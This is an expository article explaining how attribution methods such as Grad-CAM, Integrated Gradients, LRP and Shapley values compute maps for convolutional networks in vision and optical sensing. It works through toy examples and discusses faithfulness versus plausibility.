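# Explaining convolutional networks in computer vision and optics: what the case studies show

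## Convolutional networks and what an explanation of one should tell

A convolutional neural network, or convolutional network, is a program that turns a grid of numbers, most often an image, into a prediction by sliding small filters over the grid and combining their responses. A training procedure adjusts the filters on labelled examples until the network's predictions match the labels. Engineers used such networks in the 1990s to recognise written characters. They became the standard tool of computer vision after 2012, when a deep convolutional network beat all earlier results in ImageNet, a contest in classifying photographs. Convolutional networks now also process X-rays, chemical spectra and the light that leaves an optical fibre.

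A trained network is a long chain of multiplications and additions, with anywhere from thousands to hundreds of millions of weights. An engineer can print every weight and still not know why one image was classified as "cancer" and the next as "healthy". Many papers therefore include a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a network's prediction produced afterwards, without changing the network. This is usually an attribution map, a picture that gives each pixel, region or wavelength a number for its part in the prediction. Grad-CAM is the best known of several methods for computing one. Whether a map looks right to a doctor or an engineer is easily confused with whether it accurately describes the network, but these are separate questions.

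### From a grid of numbers to a probability

*A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) describes the basic operation step by step. A filter is a small grid of weights, say 3 × 3. The network places it over one corner of the input, multiplies each weight by the number underneath, adds the nine products and writes the sum into an output grid. It then moves the filter along and repeats this. The completed grid, called a feature map, records how strongly the filter responded at each position. A layer usually has many filters, each producing its own feature map. A filter uses the same nine weights at every position, and each output depends on only nine inputs, whereas in a fully connected layer every output has a separate weight for every input.

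If every row of a 6 × 6 grey image is 0 0 1 1 1 1, with 0 for dark and 1 for bright, the image has a dark strip on the left and a bright area on the right. A filter whose three rows are each −1 0 1 gives a response of 0 over an even area, because its negative and positive weights cancel. Where dark changes to bright, each row of the filter contributes 1, so the response is 3. A 3-pixel filter fits into a 6-pixel width at four positions, so the feature map is 4 × 4, and each of its rows is 3 3 0 0. In general, an input of width *i*, with *p* zeros added at each end and a filter of width *k* that moves *s* pixels at a time, gives a map of width ⌊(*i* + 2*p* − *k*)/*s*⌋ + 1. An edge from bright to dark would give a response of −3. Most networks then apply a simple non-linear function that sets negative responses to zero or shrinks them.

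Pooling then summarises small blocks of the feature map by their largest or average value. Keeping the largest value in each 2 × 2 block leaves a 2 × 2 grid whose rows read 3 0. If the edge shifts one pixel to the left, so that each image row reads 0 1 1 1 1 1, the rows of the feature map change to 3 0 0 0 but the pooled grid stays the same. Designers value pooling for this tolerance to small shifts, but it also discards detail that an explanation could use. The pooled grid no longer shows where in the left half the edge lay, so a map that starts from the late layers of a network will be coarse even when printed at high resolution.

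Real networks stack many such layers. The filters of a second layer slide over the feature maps of the first and can respond to arrangements of edges, such as a corner or a stripe, and later layers combine these. Finally, the network computes one number for each class, called the class score or logit. Suppose the toy network has the classes "edge on the left" and "edge on the right", and each score is half the sum of the matching column of the pooled grid. The scores are then 3 and 0. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05.

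That last step makes the probability of each class depend on the scores of all the classes. If the score for "right" fell from 0 to −2 and nothing else changed, the probability of "left" would rise to 0.99 without any further evidence for a left edge. An explanation of the class score can therefore differ from an explanation of the probability for the same image, and anyone who publishes a map should state which of the two it explains.

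### Photographs, spectra and camera frames

A colour photograph enters the network as three grids, for red, green and blue, and each filter in the first layer has a slice of weights for each grid. A spectrum has only one axis. In Raman spectroscopy, for example, a chemist shines a laser on a sample and measures the intensity of the scattered light at each shift in frequency; the peaks are characteristic of the substance. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Raman Spectrum Recognition* (2017) feeds the whole spectrum to the network as one row of intensities, and the filters slide along that row. Engineers have long used such filters in signal processing, with weights they chose in advance. A convolutional network instead learns the weights in training, as *Reevaluating Convolutional Neural Networks for Spectral Analysis* (2025) points out, so nobody knows beforehand whether a given filter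 will respond to a peak, to the slope beneath it or to the instrument's noise.

Optical sensors supply a third kind of input. Coherent light that travels through a multimode fibre or scatters inside a cloudy material reaches the camera as a speckle pattern, a grainy pattern of bright and dark spots that changes when anything along the way bends, warms or moves. Shen, Tsuji and colleagues (2026), in *A thin and soft optical tactile sensor for highly sensitive object perception*, used this principle to build a touch sensor from a slab of silicone, a laser fibre and a small camera. Their network passes the central 128 × 128 pixels of the frame through three rounds of 3 × 3 filters and 2 × 2 pooling, then a fully connected layer of 256 units, and outputs the place of contact, the force or the type of surface. The network in *Multimode fiber based high-dimensional light analyzer* (2025) outputs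 the wavelength and polarisation of the incoming light. Wavelength and polarisation are continuous quantities, so an explanation has to account for a measured value rather than a class score.

The arithmetic is the same in all these cases, but some maps are harder to read than others. A coloured patch on a photograph covers something a viewer can name, and one on a spectrum covers a band a chemist can look up, but a patch on a speckle image covers neither. In *A Multimode-Fiber Speckle Sensing Node with a Press-Robust Quantized Network*, Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wound three metres of fibre around nine segments of cooling pipe to detect local heating. A temperature change anywhere along the fibre alters the speckle pattern at its exit, so no pixel corresponds to a place on the pipe. Half of the network's input consists of nineteen measures of how the pattern changed over time, repeated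 to fill a 56 × 56 grid. A bright spot in that half of an attribution map would identify a measure rather than a location. The alarm depends on the score for "heating" minus the score for "normal", so a map of the heating score alone would explain only half of the decision.

Convolutional networks have lost some of this ground to transformers, which cut an image into fixed-size patches and compute relations among all of them at once. *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) notes that transformers can outperform convolutional networks in a variety of vision tasks. According to *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* (2025), transformers commonly do better when data are plentiful, but convolutional networks do better when data are limited, because their design builds in the assumption that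 neighbouring pixels are related.

Scientists with a few hundred or a few thousand images are often in the first position, and their choice of networks reflects this. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* (Goodmaker, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) counted 127 studies that classified photographs of the mouth. Of these, 115 used a convolutional network and 25 used a transformer, including 17 that combined the two. The transformers appeared mainly from 2024 onwards. Hardware is another reason to keep the older design. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a transformer with seven billion weights, along with small convolutional networks trained to reproduce its outputs for use on devices with little computing power.

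### What people want an explanation for

People who ask "Why did the network predict this?" may want quite different things. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) argues that designers of explanation methods should start from a purpose, because the purpose determines how to evaluate the method. Most of the maps in the literature on images and optical signals serve one of four purposes.

Engineers want to find shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the collected data but not in the intended use. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a network that detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

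Geirhos and colleagues also built a toy case with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. A network could separate them by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or by position. All three rules pass a test on further pictures from the same collection. The network had used position, and it did no better than chance when the shapes were moved. The network was fully connected, and they remark that a convolutional network's design would prevent it from taking this shortcut. That is true only if its last layers discard position. The toy network described earlier, whose class scores treat the left and right columns differently, keeps enough information about position to make the same mistake.

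Since an ordinary accuracy test cannot expose a shortcut, an engineer looking for one needs a map that shows what the network used, including cues it should not have used. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022) similarly concludes that an explanation used in an audit should above all be faithful to the model, open about its own limits and complete. The engineer can then settle the matter by removing the suspected cue, or breaking its link with the label, and checking whether the prediction changes. Builders of optical sensors can sometimes do this in the apparatus. Lou and colleagues locked the camera's exposure so that overall brightness could not become a shortcut. Pressing the fibre can also disturb the speckle as much as a rise of 1 °C, so a network that relied only on the size of the disturbance would mistake a press for heating. They therefore recorded deliberate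 presses and trained the network to reject them.

A doctor, a patient or a loan applicant more often wants one prediction justified. The end users interviewed for *EUCA* (2021) wanted explanations to help them decide how far to trust a system, detect bias, resolve disagreements, learn something or write a report. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) lists legal reasons for explanations, including the ability to contest a decision and to check an individual result. For these uses, a natural test is a trial that measures whether people decide better with the explanation than without it.

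Such a trial meets a real need, but it does not show that the explanation is true. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would perform better as a result, but the highlighting would reveal nothing about how the system reached any answer. The paper is about language software, but its argument also applies to images.

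Some users only want to locate an object. A network trained on whole-image labels ("tumour", "no tumour") may yield a map that marks the tumour well enough to save someone the work of outlining it. The test is how well the map overlaps an outline drawn by an expert. What the network used is secondary for this purpose, and overlap does not establish it. The map may overlap the outline well even if the network did not use the tumour, and an accurate map may overlap it poorly because the network relied on something outside the outline.

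The most ambitious purpose is to learn something about the physical world, such as which wavelengths distinguish two minerals or which part of a speckle pattern carries information about temperature. For this, the map must be right about the network, and the network's rule must reflect the phenomenon rather than the instrument or the data collection method. In the pneumonia case, readers of a perfectly accurate map would have learned about hospital equipment and nothing about lungs. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* recommends simulation for this purpose because the experimenter knows the process that generated the data and can check whether the explanation recovers it. With real measurements, the explanation has to be checked against physical theory or a new experiment.

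### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the network actually used, while plausibility is how closely it matches what a person expects the network to use. Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be convincing regardless of whether it is faithful or the model's answer was correct.

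Suppose a hospital photographs suspected cancers with one scanner and routine cases with another, and the first scanner prints a small mark in the corner of every image. A network trained on these images learns to output "cancer" when the mark is present. One explanation method produces a map that highlights the lesion. The radiologist finds this map plausible because she would have looked there too, but it is unfaithful, because the network relied on the mark. Another method highlights the corner and leaves the lesion blank. This map is faithful, though it looks like a malfunction. Covering the mark would make the cancer score collapse, while covering the lesion would leave it unchanged, which would confirm that the second map is correct.

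Now suppose that a second hospital has only one scanner, and that its network really does use the lesion. A map highlighting the lesion would then be both plausible and faithful. It could also be identical to the first hospital's map, so expert approval of a map is evidence only of plausibility, no matter how many experts approve. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the more general point that an explanation may be correct about the world and still misdescribe a model that reached the same conclusion by another route. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement and human-supplied labels should have no part in a test of faithfulness.

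Choosing a replacement for them is harder. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes that researchers have to rely on proxies, and that different proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different verdicts. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the proxies to three assumptions. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. In the stars and moons example, rules based on shape, size and position agree throughout the original collection but have nothing else in common, so two models would also have to agree on inputs that nobody has collected before we could conclude that they reason in the same way. Another assumption is that a model treats similar inputs alike if and only if its reasoning on them is similar. Under this assumption, a map that changes completely between two nearly identical images with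 the same prediction is unfaithful.

The remaining assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing, is that the parts of an input contribute independently. The common test of deleting the pixels that a map ranks highest relies on this assumption, which can easily fail. If a network outputs "cancer" whenever it detects either a lesion or a scanner mark, covering only one of them in an image with both won't change the output, so the test would wrongly suggest that neither mattered.

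Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that no method will be faithful on every input, because an explanation simplifies the computation it describes and so must lose something. They propose asking instead how faithful a method is, and for which networks and inputs. Several kinds of evidence can help answer this. Mathematical analysis can prove that a map must, or cannot, depend on what the network has learned. Experimenters can plant a cue themselves, so that they know the right explanation before they compute a map, and in some optical devices the physics determines which part of the signal can carry the information. Auditors of image classifiers can use a map to find a suspected shortcut and then remove the cue. Comparisons with expert markings measure plausibility, trials with users measure usefulness, and surveys of application papers record how often authors run any of these checks on the maps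 they publish.

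## How the methods compute their maps and images

A trained network is a mathematical function, so anyone who has its weights can differentiate it, read out its intermediate results or feed it altered inputs. Attribution methods compute their maps by doing one or more of these things. The choice of method matters because two methods can mark opposite places in the same image even when both work as designed.

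In the formulas below, *S* is the class score, *x* is the input with pixels *xᵢ*, and *Aₖ*(*p*) is the value of feature map *k* at position *p*. The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

### Gradients at the pixels

If the class score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the weights would state how much each pixel counts. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but in the close neighbourhood of any one image it behaves approximately like one. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the weights of this local approximation as their map. These weights are the partial derivatives ∂S/∂xᵢ, which together form the gradient. Backpropagation, the same procedure that computes weight adjustments during training, yields all of them in one pass from the output back to the input. A colour pixel has three derivatives,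 and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest in absolute value:

M(p) = max over colours of |∂S/∂x(p)|

A large value in a gradient map means that a slight change to the pixel would change the score a lot, not that the pixel produced the score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the difference with a one-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so the gradient map is blank, even though setting x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. This effect is called saturation.

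Gradient × input, usually credited to Shrikumar and colleagues (2016), multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value:

G(i) = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

For a purely linear score, multiplying the gradient by the pixel's value gives exactly the pixel's contribution to the total. The multiplication doesn't fix saturation, because the product is still zero wherever the gradient is zero. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if black has the value 0, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the network correctly recognises it. The multiplication can also add edges from the photograph to a map whose gradients contain none, which makes the map look sharper without adding information about the network.

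Gradient maps of the same network may look noticeably different depending on how the gradient is displayed. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, where the derivatives are negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark one. For handwritten digits, which are always white on black, the sign is informative. Smilkov and colleagues also capped the largest values at about the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost entirely black.

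Raw gradient maps tend to look like scattered dots. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivatives fluctuate over tiny distances. They moved an image by an amount too small for a person to notice and watched the derivative at one pixel swing strongly, although the network classified every image along the way correctly. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image *n* times and averages the maps:

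M̂(x) = (1/n) Σₘ M(x + noiseₘ)

*SmoothGrad* recommends noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of pixel values and reports little change beyond 50 samples. The same averaging also works with other gradient methods. The added noise pushes some pixels outside the valid brightness range. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) advises keeping the perturbed images within that range, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes up to 12.62% of the remaining noise to out-of-range samples.

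It is less clear whether smoothing makes the map more faithful to the network. Smilkov and colleagues had no known right answer to compare their maps with, so they judged them by eye. They concede that the scattered dots might accurately reflect what the network does, in which case SmoothGrad would be removing real information. In either case, SmoothGrad measures something slightly different from the plain gradient, because it describes a neighbourhood of images instead of a single image.

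Guided backpropagation produces much crisper pictures by changing the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation lets a derivative through a ReLU only if the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass. The deconvolutional network in Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) lets it through only if the derivative itself is positive. Guided backpropagation, introduced by Springenberg and colleagues in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), requires both. For example, a derivative of −3 that reaches a ReLU whose input was positive passes through in ordinary backpropagation but becomes 0 in the guided version.

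As *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains, a pixel therefore appears in the map only if at least one path from it to the output has every ReLU active and every derivative positive. The map omits all evidence against the class, and most of its pixels are exactly zero. *Striving for Simplicity* acknowledges that the result is no longer a true gradient. It also depends little on the class. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) obtained nearly identical guided maps for "cat" and "dog" from a photograph containing both, which is a serious defect in a method meant to explain why the network chose one of them.

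### Integrated Gradients and the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with saturation by collecting gradients along a whole path instead of at its end. They choose a baseline *x′*, an input that stands for the absence of information, and move in a straight line from the baseline to the actual image. The attribution of pixel *i* is

IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral, which averages the slope over the path, is therefore ½. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the entire change in the output, whereas the plain gradient at the input is 0.

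This agreement is no accident. As *t* goes from 0 to 1, the score changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's distance times its derivative. Adding up a rate of change along a path gives the total change, so

Σᵢ IG(i) = S(x) − S(x′)

This property is called completeness. It lets researchers add up the attributions to find how much a group of inputs contributed to a prediction score. In a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given target, Sundararajan and colleagues reported that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of one prediction score and all other pairs −3%. In another chemistry network, several atoms of the same molecule received identical attributions although they had different neighbours. When the researchers inspected the network's design, they found a fault that explained this. The architecture did not fully combine the features of atoms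 with those of atom pairs.

A program approximates the integral with a sum over *m* steps. If it counts the slope at the corner as zero, the one-input network gets 0.5 with four steps, 0.9 with 20 and 0.99 with 200. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral. By completeness, the map should sum to the change in score, so they advise users to compare the two and add steps if they disagree.

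Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the variables. For example, if the score is x₁x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1), the straight-line path gives x₁ and x₂ ½ each. A path that raises x₁ first and then x₂ gives x₁ 0 and x₂ 1, which also add up to 1. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) constructs a case in which the input is (1, 0) and the path raises x₂ to 1 before bringing it down again. There x₁ receives 1 and x₂ receives −1, although x₂ is 0 in both the baseline and the input.

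The straight-line path has the advantage of treating interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that it corresponds to the Aumann–Shapley rule, which economists use to divide a joint cost. Other paths are still used, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) points out that they keep completeness and may lose only this equal treatment.

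The baseline has at least as much influence as the path. Sundararajan and colleagues want it to have a score near zero and contain no signal, and for photographs they use a black image. A score near zero is not enough, because a picture of a microscope could be altered imperceptibly until it scored zero for "elephant", and the map would then partly describe the microscope. They defined the method for outputs between 0 and 1, such as a probability. The logit of a black image may be far from zero, and then the map accounts only for the difference between the image's score and the baseline's.

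A black baseline also reproduces the problem of the black ball. The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero wherever the image is black, so those pixels get zero attribution, however much the network relies on them. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) describes this weakness and mentions random noise as an alternative baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues agree that noise is equally free of objects, but they expect black to give cleaner edges. For a camera that records laser speckle, a black frame would mean that the laser was off, and there is no reason to expect a sensible score for that frame from a network trained only with the laser on.

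### Weighted sums of feature maps

Class activation mapping, or CAM, avoids the long way back to the pixels and works with the last feature maps. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks that reduce each of these maps to a single number by adding up or averaging its values, a step called global average pooling, and then compute the class score as a weighted sum of those numbers. The order of the two sums makes no difference:

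S = Σₖ wₖ Σₚ Aₖ(p) = Σₚ Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(p)

The inner sum on the right, M(p) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(p), is the CAM map. Its values add up to the class score, so each value is that position's exact share of the score. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the round upper part and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part.

Class activation mapping requires a particular architecture. Zhou and colleagues removed the fully connected layers from well-known networks, added a convolutional layer and global average pooling, and trained the modified networks further. Most of them lost 1–2% in classification performance. The resulting maps explain the modified network, so they are of little help to someone who needs to explain the original.

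Selvaraju and colleagues removed that restriction with Grad-CAM. It replaces the weight *wₖ* with the average derivative of the class score over the *Z* positions of feature map *k*:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σₚ ∂S/∂Aₖ(p)

L(p) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(p) )

The final ReLU discards negative values, which the paper attributes mostly to other classes in the image. The program then enlarges the map to the size of the image and colours it. The method needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass. *S* may be any differentiable output, including the score for a word in a caption. In a network with global average pooling, Grad-CAM gives the same picture as CAM. The ReLU may be unsuitable for a network that outputs a physical quantity, such as a wavelength, because a region that lowers the predicted wavelength is just as informative as one that raises it.

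Because Grad-CAM averages the derivatives over all positions, its map can highlight the wrong position when a feature affects the score differently from one position to another. Suppose a network has a single feature map with the values (4, 2) at two positions, and the derivatives of the score there are (−1, 5). If the rest of the network is linear, with no constant term, the score is 4 × (−1) + 2 × 5 = 6, so the first position lowers the score by 4 and the second raises it by 10. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives to 2 and returns the map (8, 4), which is highest at the position that lowered the score.

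It is easy to check which position mattered. Setting the first value to zero raises the score from 6 to 10, while setting the second to zero lowers it to −4. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, therefore leave out the averaging and multiply each value by its own derivative:

H(p) = Σₖ Aₖ(p) × ∂S/∂Aₖ(p)

In the example, HiResCAM gives (−4, 10), which sums to 6. Removing negative values and scaling to a maximum of 1, as is usual, turns the Grad-CAM map into (1, 0.5) and the HiResCAM map into (0, 1).

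The same problem occurs in the toy network with the classes "edge on the left" and "edge on the right". Each row of its pooled grid is 3 0, and the score for "right" is half the sum of the right-hand column, so it is 0. The derivatives of that score are 0 in the left column and ½ in the right, so their average is ¼. Grad-CAM for "right" multiplies the whole grid by ¼ and therefore marks the left column, which the score does not use. HiResCAM returns zeros everywhere, as it should for a score of zero.

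Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM exactly reflects the class score when it uses the last convolutional layer and only one fully connected layer follows. This guarantee does not hold with several fully connected layers or at an earlier convolutional layer. If the network ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, every position of a feature map has the same derivative, so averaging the derivatives changes nothing and the CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps agree.

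Grad-CAM++ addresses a different complaint, that Grad-CAM fades out small objects and repeated ones. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, imagine three feature maps of 80 cells in which 15, 4 and 2 cells respond, each with a derivative of 1. Grad-CAM gives them the weights 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest pattern nearly vanishes although each responding cell matters equally. They replace the plain average with a weighted one that ignores negative derivatives:

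wₖ = Σₚ αₖ(p) × ReLU(∂Y/∂Aₖ(p))

Here Y = exp(S), an exponential that makes higher derivatives easy to compute. If *g* is ∂S/∂Aₖ(p) and the layers above contain only linear steps and ReLUs, the coefficient is

αₖ(p) = g² / (2g² + g³ Σ_q Aₖ(q))

where *q* runs over all positions of the map. The cost stays close to that of Grad-CAM. In the simplified case of three feature maps, choosing coefficients that add up to 1 over the responding cells gives all three maps the same weight. The method does not help with the two-position example, however. The derivative of −1 drops out, the derivative of 5 gets the coefficient 25/800, and the whole feature map still receives one positive weight. The result is proportional to (4, 2) and peaks in the wrong place again.

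Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, distrust derivatives as weights altogether. In one of their examples, the feature map with the highest Grad-CAM weight, which covered an animal's head, raised the score least when they showed the network only the part of the image it marked. Score-CAM turns this trial into the method. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to values between 0 and 1, multiplies the image by it and runs the network on the result. The weight is the gain in score over a baseline image:

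wₖ = S(x × maskₖ) − S(x′)

The paper describes the next step in two ways. Its algorithm applies a softmax across the gains of all the feature maps, so that the weights are positive and sum to 1. Its text recommends using the class probability instead of the logit, because the logit version for "cat" also highlighted a dog. With softmax weights, even a feature map that counts against the class adds to the picture. A lone feature map always gets a weight of 1, so the two-position example again gives (4, 2). Score-CAM is also much slower, since it needs one forward pass per feature map, and the last convolutional layer of a common network has several hundred feature maps.

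All these maps are coarse. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives 7 × 7 or 14 × 14 as typical sizes for an image of 224 × 224 pixels, so each cell covers a square 32 or 16 pixels wide. The smooth outlines in published figures come from interpolation. Earlier layers produce 56 × 56 maps, but these are noisier and separate the classes less well. Domeniconi and colleagues multiply early maps by late ones to get detail that still relates to the class. Guided Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues proposed in the original Grad-CAM paper, multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map. All the fine detail in the result comes from the guided backpropagation map, so it has the defects described above.

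### Passing the score back layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the class score at the output and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each share again until it reaches the pixels. Bach and colleagues introduced it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions* (2015). A unit *j* with the value *aⱼ* contributes *aⱼwⱼₘ* to unit *m* above it, and it receives relevance in proportion:

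Rⱼ = Σₘ [ aⱼwⱼₘ / (zₘ + ε·sign(zₘ)) ] × Rₘ

Here *zₘ* is the total input to unit *m*, including its constant term, and ε is a small positive number. On the linear part of the two-position example, the contributions are −4 and 10, which add up to 6, so the rule returns (−4, 10), as HiResCAM does.

The small number ε limits how large the relevance shares become when contributions nearly cancel. If contributions of 10 and −9.9 add up to 0.1, a relevance of 1 would split into 100 and −99. With ε = 0.1 the shares shrink to 50 and −49.5, but half the relevance is lost. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) used ε = 0.001 for its pictures. Other versions of LRP treat positive and negative contributions separately, so "we used LRP" identifies the calculation only if the rule is also given.

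According to Draelos and Carin, the ε rule is equivalent to gradient × input, except that the ratio of output to input replaces the slope at each non-linear step. For a ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 if the input is positive and 0 if it is negative. In a network whose only non-linear steps are ReLUs, this form of LRP with a very small ε therefore returns gradient × input. Sundararajan and colleagues say that LRP gets past flat regions, where the gradient is zero, but the ε rule as written here does not. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the ReLU outputs 0, so the constant term keeps all the relevance and x gets none.

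DeepLIFT does step over them. Shrikumar and colleagues, in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), run the network on a baseline as well and compare each unit's two values. At a non-linear step they replace the slope with the ratio of the differences:

multiplier = (output − baseline output) / (input − baseline input)

In the one-input network, x goes from 0 to 2, so the ReLU's input 1 − x goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The ReLU's multiplier is therefore (0 − 1)/(−1 − 1) = ½. The steps before and after the ReLU each contribute a factor of −1, so the product is ½. Multiplying this by the change of 2 in x gives 1, the same answer as Integrated Gradients but with one backward pass. However, the chain rule that holds for slopes does not hold in general for ratios over finite steps, so DeepLIFT can return different maps for two networks that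 compute the same function, as Sundararajan and colleagues show with an example.

### Removing parts of the input

A more direct way to find out whether a region matters is to take it away. In the occlusion method of Zeiler and Fergus, a uniform patch slides across the image, and the map records how far the score falls at each position:

O(patch) = S(x) − S(x with the patch covered)

The method uses only the network's output, so it also works on a system whose weights are secret. A patch of 32 pixels that moves 16 pixels at a time fits into a 224-pixel image at 13 × 13 = 169 positions, and each requires a forward pass. Selvaraju and colleagues obtained similar maps from Grad-CAM with far less computation. The patch's size and colour also affect the result. A small patch may leave enough of an object visible for the score to stay high. The network was probably never trained on photographs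 with grey squares in them, and a grey patch may lower the score for that reason alone.

RISE, by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), covers many places at once. It generates random masks on a small grid and enlarges them to the size of the image, as Wang and colleagues also describe. It then runs the network on each masked image and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the score high:

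M(p) = [1/(N × average mask value)] × Σₙ S(x × maskₙ) × maskₙ(p)

The value at a pixel is roughly the mean score of the masked images in which that pixel was visible. A stable map takes thousands of runs, and a second set of random masks will give a slightly different map.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), fit a simple model to the results of such trials. Their method, LIME, first cuts the image into segments of similar colour, switches random sets of segments off and records the scores. It then looks for weights *wⱼ* that minimise

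Σ π(z) × [S(z) − w₀ − Σⱼ wⱼzⱼ]²

where *zⱼ* is 1 if segment *j* is visible and 0 if not, and π(z) gives more importance to versions close to the original. A penalty can keep most weights at zero. The map colours each segment by its weight, so its outlines come from the segmentation program and reveal nothing about the network. Sundararajan and colleagues add that the altered images may all lie in a flat region of the score, in which case LIME has the same trouble as the gradient.

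Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint gain among players. With *n* regions as the players, let *v*(*T*) be the score when only the regions in the set *T* are visible. The share of region *i* is

φᵢ = Σ over sets T without i of [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [v(T with i) − v(T)]

The Shapley value of region *i* is the average amount by which the score rises when that region appears, over all orders in which the regions could appear. Like Integrated Gradients, Shapley values satisfy completeness. They have an advantage over occlusion in the earlier example of a network that outputs "cancer" if it detects either a lesion or a scanner mark, where occlusion gives both cues a value of 0. If the score is 1 with either cue and 0 with neither, whichever cue appears first raises it from 0 to 1. Each cue comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a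 Shapley value of ½.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can divide the same total differently. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the score is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives everything to the first input, which is the smaller one along the whole straight line from baseline to input. Shapley values give ½ to each, because the score rises only when the second input is added, whichever one that is. The researchers call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective, which is fair because the two methods define "contribution" differently and no experiment on the network will settle which definition is right.

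Computing exact Shapley values for pixels is infeasible. A 100 × 100 image has 10,000 pixels, which can be ordered in 10,000! ways, and even one order requires about 10,000 runs of the network. Programs therefore use larger regions, sample some of the orders or use faster approximations. Deep SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), passes multipliers back through the network as DeepLIFT does, with each multiplier defined by the Shapley values of one small component. It commonly averages the result over a set of baseline images, and the map then accounts for the difference between the image's score and the average score of that set. Deep SHAP is fast because it treats the components separately, but its output is therefore an approximation to the Shapley values of the whole network.

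A further group of methods searches for a mask instead of sampling many. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, look for a small set of pixels that is sufficient to keep the network's output unchanged. Their method, SEAMS, adjusts a soft mask to minimise

average of ‖g(x̃) − g(x)‖² + λα

where *g* is the chosen output, *x̃* is the image with everything outside the mask replaced and slightly distorted at random, and α limits how much may stay visible. The replacement mixes a blurred copy of the image with a strongly distorted one, which avoids the grey squares of occlusion. The search takes 2,000 steps for each image. Networks of different design often needed different pixels to keep their outputs equally well.

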